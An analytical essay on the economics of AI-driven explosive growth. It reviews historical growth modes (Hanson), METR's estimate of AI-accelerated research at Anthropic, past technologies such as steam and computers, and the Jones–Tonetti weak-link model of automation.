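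The historical argument also assumes that the number of workers drives invention. Some economists think institutions, such as secure property rights, matter more. Kremer himself notes that China and India had low research productivity for their size. If institutions determined the pace of invention in the past, adding AI workers to an economy with the same laws and firms might do less than the model predicts. Erdil and Besiroglu say this possibility should lower confidence in explosive growth, though they still find the argument persuasive.

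The doubts about early population data weaken the historical precedent but not the theory. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that if the past turned out to be a series of growth modes, standard growth models would still predict explosive growth from full automation, but with less historical support. The calculation for the AI economy uses no figures from before 1900, but it does depend on the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find and on AI being able to do the work.

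In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He combined a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. AI has advanced so much since then that the 30 percent figure is out of date, but the one-third figure is less affected because it concerns the economics. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50 percent.

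### Evidence from one AI company

Part of the loop may already be operating inside AI companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic, which develops Claude, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

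The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the tests, and fall to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

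METR's estimate covers one sector, and progress on tests is not the same as economic output. Faster research at an AI company does not show that research is speeding up in medicine, energy or manufacturing, or that AI workers can replace people across the economy.

Even within AI research, a year of faster progress does not show that the loop has returned, because a one-time increase in effort could have the same effect. In the research equation with m = 1, doubling research effort once would double the pace of progress at first, but the pace would then fall back as ideas became harder to find. If the loop were operating, progress would keep accelerating as better AI added to the research effort.

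## Whether a faster starting rate makes the next transition faster

Some forecasters infer from today's faster starting rate that an AI transition would be far quicker than industrialisation and lead to far faster growth. Whether that follows depends on whether one expects the next transition to repeat the factor by which growth rose, the percentage points it gained, or the length of the transition relative to the time the economy had previously taken to double.

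### Multiplying growth or adding to it

Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes an estimate from The Economist that world output grew 0.1 percent a year over the 17 centuries before 1700. In the twentieth century it grew roughly 2.8 percent a year. The growth rate rose by a factor of about 28, or 2.7 percentage points. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, an increase by the same factor would bring it to 84 percent, and output would double every 14 months. An increase of the same number of percentage points would bring it to 5.7 percent, and output would double every 12 or 13 years.

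The factor depends on which centuries count as the starting point. Maddison's growth rate for 1000 to 1500 gives a factor of 19 and a forecast of 56 percent a year, while his rate for 1500 to 1820 gives a factor of about 9 and a forecast of 26 percent. Adding percentage points instead gives a forecast between 5.5 and 5.7 percent with either rate. This stability is not evidence for adding, because subtracting any very small number from 2.8 gives nearly the same answer.

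A new technology would multiply the existing growth rate if it sped up whatever growth was already happening, for instance by letting every researcher and builder work several times as fast. It would add to that rate if it contributed a separate stream of improvements. But growth after the transition might depend only on the new technology, for example on how quickly machines can build more machines, and then the old growth rate would not help predict the new one.

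There is some evidence on a related question, whether productivity grows by a constant percentage or a constant amount each year. If a productivity index starts at 100 and gains 2.5 points every year, it grows 2.5 percent in the first year but only 1.25 percent in the year after it reaches 200, forty years later. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared how well each pattern predicted productivity ten years ahead. On American data from 1890 to 2022, assuming constant amounts worked so much better that the estimated probability in its favour was close to one. It also gave better predictions in most of the 23 countries they studied, where assuming constant percentages made forecast errors 30 to 60 percent larger.

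American productivity growth sped up in the 1930s, which neither model could predict. With productivity set at 1 in 1890, the annual gain rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07, a three-and-a-half-fold increase, but percentage growth rose only from about 1.5 to 2 percent a year. If another technology added the same 0.05 a year, it would raise percentage growth less in a richer economy, by half a percentage point at a productivity level of 10 compared with 5 points at a level of 1. But the work of Jones and colleagues mostly describes growth between breaks like this one and gives no estimate of how large the next break might be.

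### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of growth modes. He multiplied the current growth rate to forecast how fast the economy would grow in the next mode if it resembled the earlier ones.

Hanson's data are 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population by assuming that population grew faster where people were less poor. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, based partly on genetic evidence. These include about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level, so the series mostly follows population until the last few centuries.

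In the simplest version, total output is a sum of parts that each grow at their own constant rate:

Y = c₁ 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here t is time, each D is a doubling time and each c sets a part's initial size. A fast-growing part can be negligible for thousands of years and then overtake the rest. With four parts, the average error was 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

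One of the four parts doubled every 58 years, and Hanson could find no natural interpretation for it. Its role was to smooth the change from farming to industry, which a sum of three parts made too abrupt. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode, U, with a new one, V:

Y = (U^p + V^p)^(1/p)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. The power p sets how abrupt the switch is. When p is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When p is very large, total output is close to that of whichever mode is bigger, so growth jumps as soon as the new mode overtakes the old. When p is close to zero, the change is very gradual. Hanson takes a power above 1 to mean that the two modes are substitutes, and a power below 1 to mean that they are complements.

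The table shows the doubling times he estimated and the year from which each mode was the largest.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

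Hanson prefers the CES version, which has an average error of 1.7 percent. Its estimate of p is 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry.

These powers imply a length for each transition. In the CES form, the growth rate of total output is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes. The ratio of the new mode's weight to the old mode's grows at p times the gap between their growth rates. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10 to 90 percent, that ratio has to increase 81-fold, which takes

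4.4 / (p × gap) years

because 4.4 is the natural logarithm of 81. Farming grew about 0.08 percentage points a year faster than hunting, so the first switch took about 2,400 years. The gap between industry and farming was about 11 points, so the second took about 430 years. With a power of 1, it would have taken only 40.

The transition to industry took fewer years than the transition to farming because industry grew so much faster, but it was smoother than the difference in growth rates alone would imply. Hanson suggests that farming largely replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better technology.

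Taken literally, that explanation fits poorly with a date of 2020 for industry overtaking the old mode, because farming had become a small part of the world economy long before then. Hanson therefore considers whether the new mode was organised science instead. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output at that time took around a century to double.

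Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author on AI and explosive growth, explains the smoothness differently. Industrialisation reached Britain and the Netherlands first, then the rest of Europe, Japan and other countries. Because countries industrialised at different times, world growth would rise gradually even if each country changed quickly. The low power would then reflect how slowly industry spread, and a technology that reached every country at once could produce a sharper change. But growth in Britain also climbed for decades, and Erdil accepts that the spread of industry between countries does not explain all of the smoothness.

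Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that a sum of exponentials requires every later mode to exist from the beginning, among our ape-like ancestors. This requirement is already absurd in much more recent times. In the four-part version, industry made up about half of world output in 1903, enough to support perhaps 2.5 billion people at subsistence level. If industrial output halves every 15 years going back in time, then before about 1430 it was too small to support one person.

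Hanson addresses this by suggesting that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. The formula would then describe how output changes after a mode begins, but not explain why the mode begins.

### From doubling times to a forecast of weeks

In the CES version, farming doubled 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compares hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains. Hunting doubled 152 times as fast as maximum brain size, which doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode.

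Robin Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* gives a doubling time of "a week to a month" after the next transition. But it assumes that the world economy now doubles every 15 years and that growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, which implies 3 to 13 weeks. The quoted range better fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model, which would give 1.3 to 5.5 weeks with the same factors. Using the factor of 60 with 6.3 years is inconsistent, though, because the 60 comes from dividing farming's 900-year doubling time by 15. Dividing 900 by 6.3 gives a factor of over 140.

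Using the more recent doubling time of 23 years for industry lengthens the forecast doubling time further. Industry would then have grown only 39 times as fast as farming, and the economy would double every 5 weeks to 7 months in the next mode. Growth would be explosive under any of these forecasts, so the inconsistency does not affect the broad claim.

The 6.3 years is an extrapolation too. In Maddison's periods, world output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, when its doubling time was 14 years. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the industrial transition is only half finished, so growth is still well below its final rate of almost 12 percent a year. His fitted values imply growth of about 5.7 percent in 2020, rising each year, but the IMF forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026.

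Hanson checked the method by fitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The CES version predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century, and the sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. The CES estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, and Hanson concluded that the growth rates are more reliable than the dates. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the world has not reached that final rate, so neither estimate can be checked against it.

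His dates vary widely. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075.

In an essay reproduced in *Robin Hanson* (Finney, 2004), Hanson writes that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, growth might be 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. This agrees with the formula for the length of a switch. With the same power of 0.094 and a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the new mode's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in three years. The industrial transition took over 140 times as long because the gap in growth rates was over 140 times smaller.

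### A fast sector inside a slower economy

The part played by the gap is easier to see with two sectors and an ordinary sum. Suppose a new sector starts at 1 percent of output. The old sector is then 99 times as large, and the new one reaches half of output when it has closed that difference. This takes

ln 99 / [ln(1 + new growth) − ln(1 + old growth)] years

where growth of 3 percent is 0.03.

| Old sector's growth | New sector's growth | Years to reach half of output |
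|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 244 |
| 3% | 5% | 239 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 9.8 |
| 3% | 60% | 10.4 |

The pace of the transition depends on the gap between the new sector's growth rate and the old economy's. A sector growing 2 percent a year in a nearly stagnant economy takes about as long to reach half of output as one growing 5 percent in a modern economy. If the new sector's growth is fixed, faster growth in the old economy delays the change slightly. When the new sector grows 60 percent a year, the delay is less than a year if the old economy grows 3 percent instead of stagnating.

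For the economy growing 3 percent, total growth is 3.6 percent when the fast sector first reaches 1 percent of output. It rises to about 8 percent after five years and about 29 percent after ten. Christiano describes a similar path for an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When that part makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds 10.

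It is unclear whether any sector could keep growing 60 percent a year. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes an estimate based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. An economy that built its own machines could double roughly every year if labour were free. A new sector growing that fast would reach half of output in 7 years, instead of the 10 it would take at 60 percent. But the estimate is for an economy that no longer needs human workers, while a sector at 1 percent of output would still depend on the rest of the economy for most of its supplies.

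The example assumes that the two sectors do not affect each other and that their relative prices stay constant. If the relative price of the new sector's output fell 20 percent a year, the value of that output would grow only 28 percent a year and would take 21 years to reach half the total. If the sectors complemented each other as strongly as farming and industry do in Hanson's CES model, the new sector would take about 110 years to reach half the weight in total growth, because the power of 0.094 reduces the effect of the gap between their growth rates by more than nine tenths. If they substituted for each other as farming and hunting do in his model, it would take about 4 years. These assumptions matter far more than whether the old economy grows at 0.1 or 3 percent.

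### Comparing the length of a switch with the old doubling time

Hanson also writes, in the IEEE Spectrum article, that each transition took much less time than output had previously taken to double. Farming spread in a few thousand years, when output under hunting had doubled about every 250,000 years, and industry spread in a few centuries, when output under farming had doubled every 900 years. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gives a more exact rule, that growth rates jumped within a quarter of a previous doubling time. He takes today's doubling time to be 15 years and infers that the next transition should last about five years.

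For the world as a whole, the rule holds in its looser form. World growth rose from 0.15 percent a year before 1500 to 4.9 percent after 1950. If the change began in 1500, it took around 450 years, about half of the 909-year farming doubling time. If it began in 1700, it took 250 years, just over a quarter. Hanson's fitted values give 430 years, also about half. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, another of his posts on Overcoming Bias, says only that each transition took less than one doubling time of the economy before it, which is easier to defend.

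Britain is a harder test because the result depends on the dates and the measure of output used. At the pre-industrial growth rate of 0.6 percent a year, total output doubled in about 116 years. Crafts and Mills estimate that growth in total output began rising in 1782 and kept rising until 1857, a transition of 75 years, or about two thirds of that doubling time. They also find that growth in output per head increased twice, in the 1660s and the 1820s. If the transition ran between those dates, it took about 160 years, which is longer than the 116-year doubling time. But they estimate that output per head had no upward trend before the 1660s, so its own doubling time was infinite, and a transition of any length would satisfy the rule.

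Today's advanced economies double their output in about 33 years. Applying the British proportions to them gives a transition of 22 to 46 years, while Hanson's rule gives about five years. Britain is arguably the better comparison for how quickly a new technology changes the place where it starts, because the world figures also include the time industry took to spread.

The formula for the length of a switch shows when the rule should hold. If R is the number of times faster the new mode grows, the switch lasts

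6.3 / [p × (R − 1)]

old doubling times. In an ordinary sum, where p is 1, a 28-fold speed-up takes just under a quarter of an old doubling. A 3.4-fold speed-up, like the rise in British growth, takes 2.6 old doublings. Transitions are short by this measure when the new mode is enormously faster than the old one. The rule therefore cannot show that an AI transition would be short unless one already assumes that it would bring a very large speed-up.

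### How often growth accelerates

The growth rate before a transition could still affect how soon it begins. Christiano thinks acceleration happens somewhat at random, on a timescale roughly set by the current growth rate, so that each doubling of output brings a significant chance of faster growth. If that chance is 20 percent per doubling, an economy that doubles every 900 years has about a 2 percent chance of accelerating in any one century, compared with 62 percent for an economy that doubles every 23 years.

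Hanson's idea that a new growth mode begins when the economy reaches a certain size has a similar implication. If the next mode requires an economy 500 times as large, the economy must double about nine times, which takes about 8,000 years at the farming rate and about 200 years at the present rate. In both accounts, a faster starting rate brings the transition sooner but does not by itself determine how fast the economy grows afterwards.

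AI Impacts found some support for a timescale that shortens as the economy grows. On a log-log graph of world output against doubling time, the Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the earlier trend. But AI Impacts called its analysis very crude, and Roodman's more careful test found that growth in that period was unusually fast. Christiano himself says that decades of slower growth should now raise our estimate of the chance that slow growth continues.

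Erdil argues instead that growth went through distinct phases. Industrialisation changed many things at once, including family size, the growth of cities and forms of government, which Erdil takes as a sign of a real break. Hyperbolic growth also has trouble explaining why China and India, with their huge populations, did not industrialise first, and why growth in the richest countries then stayed so steady. American output per head has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman.

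Christiano replied that the steadiness depends on the country. British output per head roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose fivefold in the twentieth, so its growth rate more than doubled. He also repeated his objection that models with separate modes need many adjustable numbers. Both versions of Hanson's model have eight. He thinks a fair test would fit each model to the data up to some date and score its predictions for the following century, and he expects hyperbolic growth with random shocks to score best.

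The British figures made Erdil less sure. Erdil had placed the transition from farming to industry between the first half of the seventeenth century and about 1815, partly because British output per head rose sharply in the mid-seventeenth century. But total output shows no such break, and the rise in output per head may partly reflect the English Civil War. Erdil accepted this as evidence for a smoother path, but still would not trust a hyperbolic model to predict when growth will next jump.

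Erdil estimated when the industrial phase might end from the number of times output doubled in each earlier phase, which was 8.9 for hunting and 7.5 for farming. Industry has already had about ten doublings. One version of the estimate assumes that a phase has the same chance of ending in each doubling and estimates that chance from the two earlier phases. If output keeps doubling every 23 years, this implies about a 26 percent chance that the industrial phase ends within a century. Another version allows some phases to last for very many doublings, which lowers the chance to about 9 percent. Erdil prefers the first because the second gives too much weight to amounts of growth that may be physically impossible. Two completed phases are too few to show which version is right.

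### Low growth and the room for acceleration

Christiano suggests that low current growth probably makes acceleration easier. The modern starting point would be an advantage if economies that already grew fast could accelerate more easily. He thinks western countries could grow considerably faster even without fundamentally new technology. The world economy grew 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, though some of that was catch-up growth.

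The argument is strongest when acceleration means multiplying the growth rate. By Christiano's figures, British output per head grew 0.4 percent a year between 1800 and 1850 and 2.4 percent a year between 1950 and 2000. Doubling the earlier rate required an extra 0.4 percentage points, while doubling the later one would require an extra 2.4, more than the 2.0-point rise between the two periods.

The two-sector example shows the same effect. When a sector growing 60 percent a year makes up 5 percent of output, total growth is about 3.1 percent if the rest of the economy grows 0.1 percent, and about 5.9 percent if the rest grows 3 percent. The sector adds about 3 percentage points in either case, but this multiplies growth in the stagnant economy by 31 and does not quite double it in the modern one. Early in a transition, adding the historical increase in percentage points is therefore a better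 approximation than multiplying by the historical ratio. Neither method works once the new sector makes up nearly all of output, because total growth then approaches 60 percent in both economies.

### Two transitions as a guide

The human economy has been through only two such transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article counts perhaps two more by including the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but he calls these very speculative. Cold Takes considers his forecast a reasonable best guess if growth modes follow a regular pattern, but says there is no strong reason to expect one.

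Two cases cannot support a narrow forecast, even if every speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution. The next one would then have only a one in three chance of falling between the two already observed, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Including the growth of brains as a third case raises the chance of falling within the observed range to one half. The forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls "remarkably precise", gets its precision from three similar numbers, one of which measures the growth of brains rather than of an economy.

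The speed-up from hunting to farming is also very uncertain. Erdil notes that the hunting phase may have begun around 200,000 years ago instead of two million. The same number of doublings would then have taken a tenth of the time, and farming would have grown about 25 times as fast as hunting instead of 246 times. If a world economy doubles every 23 years, a 25-fold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to 11 months, and a 246-fold speed-up would shorten it to about 5 weeks.

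There have been so few transitions that we also have little reason to assume any particular technology will cause the next one. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that people can imagine thousands of feedback loops that might speed up growth, yet almost none has changed the long-run rate. He makes an exception for machines that can replace nearly all human workers, because factories can already double their equipment in weeks or months while the number of workers grows slowly. The case for AI as the next transition then depends on equipment being able to grow faster than the workforce, and would be much the same if the economy were starting from stagnation.

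## Why electricity and computers left long-run growth near 2 percent

Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer changed daily life, but none had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the American economy. Output per head in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, making it roughly 20 times as high after 150 years. The table shows Maddison's growth rates up to 2001.

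| Period | Some technologies that spread | Growth of US output per head, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | Railways, steel, electric light | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | Cars, electric factories | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | Jet aircraft, antibiotics, early computers | 2.5% |
| 1973–2001 | Personal computers, the internet | 1.9% |

Growth was fastest before most offices had computers, and it was almost the same in the internet era as in the railway era.

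In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be the next such invention, keeping growth at 2 percent for a while longer. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) likewise suggests that the economy may have needed 150 years of extraordinary innovation just to maintain its pace.

Suppose each major technology adds one percentage point to growth for 40 years and then nothing, and a new one arrives every 20 years. Two are always active, so growth is 2 percent. Each new technology replaces one that has stopped adding to growth, and without it growth would fall to 1 percent. To double growth, the next technology would have to add three points instead of one.

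The example assumes that the gains from each technology run out, which is plausible because a factory can replace its steam engine with electric motors only once. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), an article from a technology think tank, describes the exhaustion of older technologies as perhaps the best explanation for slow American productivity growth since 2007. Jones calls his own suggestion pessimistic but possible. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

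### What steam and information technology added

Economists can estimate how much a single technology adds to growth. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) did this for steam in Britain, counting the gains from having more engines per worker and from producing power more cheaply.

Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2 percent a year. Stationary engines accounted for 1.2 percent of national income, so the extra horsepower added 1.2 percent of 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points, to annual growth. Cheaper power added another 0.06 points and railways 0.26, for a total of 0.38. The table shows Crafts's results beside the estimates for American information technology by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that he uses for comparison.

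| Technology | Period | Added to growth of labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830 because Britain used so little of it. At that time, steam engines supplied no more power than waterwheels and made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about 20 pounds a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only 8 pounds by 1870, after engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers. Steam made its largest contribution about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine. For electricity in the United States, the delay was about 40 years.

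The comparison somewhat favours computers, because American price statistics adjust for improvements in computer quality. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to computers' contribution. Without it, information technology still added more in 1974–1990 than steam ever did. The estimates also leave out indirect gains, such as gains from factories clustering in cities, which Crafts thinks may have been substantial for steam after 1850.

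Between 1974 and 1990, information technology accounted for half of the growth in American output per hour, yet output per hour grew only 1.4 percent a year. Between 1996 and 2001, information technology accounted for almost three quarters of the growth, and the rate was still only 2.4 percent a year. A technology can therefore account for most of productivity growth without making that growth unusually fast.

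Everything other than information technology added between 0.64 and 0.68 points a year in all three periods, so the extra gains from computers in the late 1990s added to growth from older technologies instead of just replacing it. But productivity growth was slow again after 2007. Crafts cautions that this kind of accounting cannot show how fast the economy would have grown without computers, since firms would have invested in other things.

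### How weak links limit output

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, as Jones points out, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate and act on the answer. These tasks are weak links, which means they are necessary and limit total output however fast the other tasks get done.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of growth around this idea. Leaving out differences in how important tasks are, output is

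Y = [average of Yᵢ^p]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines perform. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, which makes the power p about −2.3. Hanson used a similar formula to combine farming and industry, but his powers were positive. With a negative power, output is zero if any task is left undone.

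Now suppose that machines make some tasks free and can do unlimited amounts of them. If those tasks accounted for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows this factor for three elasticities.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour, one third of costs | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
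| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to represent full automation of cognitive work. With their elasticity, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about a fifth.

This calculation assumes that the amount of work done in the remaining jobs stays the same, so workers displaced by the machines don't move into them. If they did, and performed those jobs as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double and output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. The 19 percent figure is therefore best read as the effect before workers have had time to move.

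Jones and Tonetti chose a low elasticity partly because studies of how easily capital can replace labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be even lower, because a firm that replaces a worker with a machine still needs the task done.

Computers provide some support for this. Information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms use far more computing power, but its price has fallen even faster than its use has grown, as the model predicts for a task that gets cheaper while others remain scarce.

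### Automation in American growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to estimate how much of past growth depended on automation. They combine official data on American business from 1950 to 2023 with estimates of the share of tasks that machines performed. To get those estimates, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that were essential throughout the period and to judge how far each was automated at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

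Productivity grew 1.2 percent a year, which the model divides up as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any gains that affect all tasks equally. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do.

To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti first calculate that the economy grew as if each worker had become 2.3 percent more effective every year. Automation can account for all of this growth. When machines take over 1.7 percent of human tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and at an elasticity of 0.3 that gain is worth 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti remark that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than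 in 1950.

With capital's share at 35 percent, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed growth. This calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate have at least average labour costs. If those costs are above average, the gap is larger.

Jones and Tonetti then find that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. The third of tasks that machines already did would have become extremely cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements to the machines would have had hardly any effect, because people would still have been doing the other two thirds of tasks.

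Growth may have stayed near 2 percent because two effects roughly offset each other. As machines improved, the tasks they already performed became a smaller part of costs, so each further improvement added less to growth. But machines also took over new tasks, so improvements in machines applied to more of the work.

The 87 percent depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points. The method could then no longer show that freezing automation would have eliminated more than a few percent of growth. The elasticity matters less. A value of 0.1 lowers the share of growth lost to 57 percent, and a value of 0.5 raises it to 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines at the same pace even if the machines had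 taken on no new tasks.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti model future growth with research driving automation. Research improves machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and part of the extra output funds more research. They assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year and that population grows by 1 percent a year. In one simulation, machines keep the lead over people that they have had across American business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

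| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of output per head in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Result by about 2060 | Income 13% above its old trend | Infinite income, unless some tasks always need people |

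The 13 percent gain over forty years adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would be hard to notice among normal booms and recessions. In the other simulation, growth explodes, but only after decades of acceleration.

These numbers are still changing. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent in the slower simulation. Jones's slides from May show growth reaching 13 percent in the faster simulation. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, dates that rate to 2040.

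The strength of the loop can be measured by the percentage by which output per head eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1 percent. Growth settles at a steady rate if this number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti calculate 0.95 for the slower simulation and 2.06 for the faster one. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, though this would take a very long time.

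The 0.95 is too close to 1 to show whether growth would settle or explode. It was calculated with capital's share of income settling at 36 percent, but the paper's formula gives 41 percent with the elasticity of 0.3 used there. That would raise the number to about 1.1, enough for growth to explode. An elasticity of 0.2, as in a later version, does give 36 percent. The difference hardly affects this century, because even at 1.1, the paper's rough formula for the date puts the explosion more than three centuries away.

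### Why the last tasks decide the outcome

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three endings. In the first, machines eventually do everything. Growth then explodes because output is proportional to the number of machines and the machines keep improving. In the second, 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and labour receives nearly all income because it is the only scarce input. In the third, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

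In the slower simulation, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. A few tasks that only people can do have little effect while people are still doing many others, but they begin to matter when nearly everything else has become cheap.

But output can grow a great deal before it reaches the limit set by even a permanent weak link. Suppose machines went from doing 81 percent of tasks to 97 percent, and their work became so cheap that it no longer limited output. People would then do 3 percent of tasks instead of 19, with more than six times as many people working on each. In the model, output per worker would be about 18 times as high, even if people never got better at their work. This assumes workers can move freely between tasks and do all of them equally well.

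Eighteenfold growth would take about 145 years at 2 percent a year, but if automation reached 97 percent within 20 years, growth would average about 15 percent a year before slowing. How fast the economy grows this century therefore depends largely on the speed of automation, even though whether growth can continue indefinitely depends on the last tasks.

### How fast machines take over the remaining work

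In the model, when capital's share of income is stable, automation's contribution to annual growth equals the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by 0.7. The table applies this rule to the historical rates of automation and to two faster ones.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Added to growth, points a year | Years from 81% to 97% automated |
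|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 2.4 | 109 |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 6 | 44 |
| 10% | 14 | 18 |
| 20% | 29 | 9 |

Explosive growth would therefore require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate and far above the starting rate in even the faster simulation.

This is the main assumption separating Jones and Tonetti from economists who consider explosive growth likely. They largely agree about full automation. Trammell and Korinek also find that growth would accelerate dramatically if machines could do all work. Erdil and Besiroglu, who do not rule out bottlenecks, count rapid automation as one of three possible drivers of explosive growth. If AI automated in ten years what earlier machines would have taken a century to automate, a century's worth of gains would arrive in those ten years.

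Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, largely because general-purpose robots should match typical human workers by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor replies that earlier machines each learned one task, whereas what today's AI learns carries over from one task to another. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy rather than human labour, but they could still limit growth. If the elasticity of substitution is low, a shortage of energy would be just as serious as a shortage of workers.

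Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution, because more than 20 years have passed since a 2005 race between driverless vehicles. But driving is a single task, so progress on it is weak evidence about a machine that could learn most tasks. Jones and Tonetti's historical data cannot settle the question either, because they end between 2017 and 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI.

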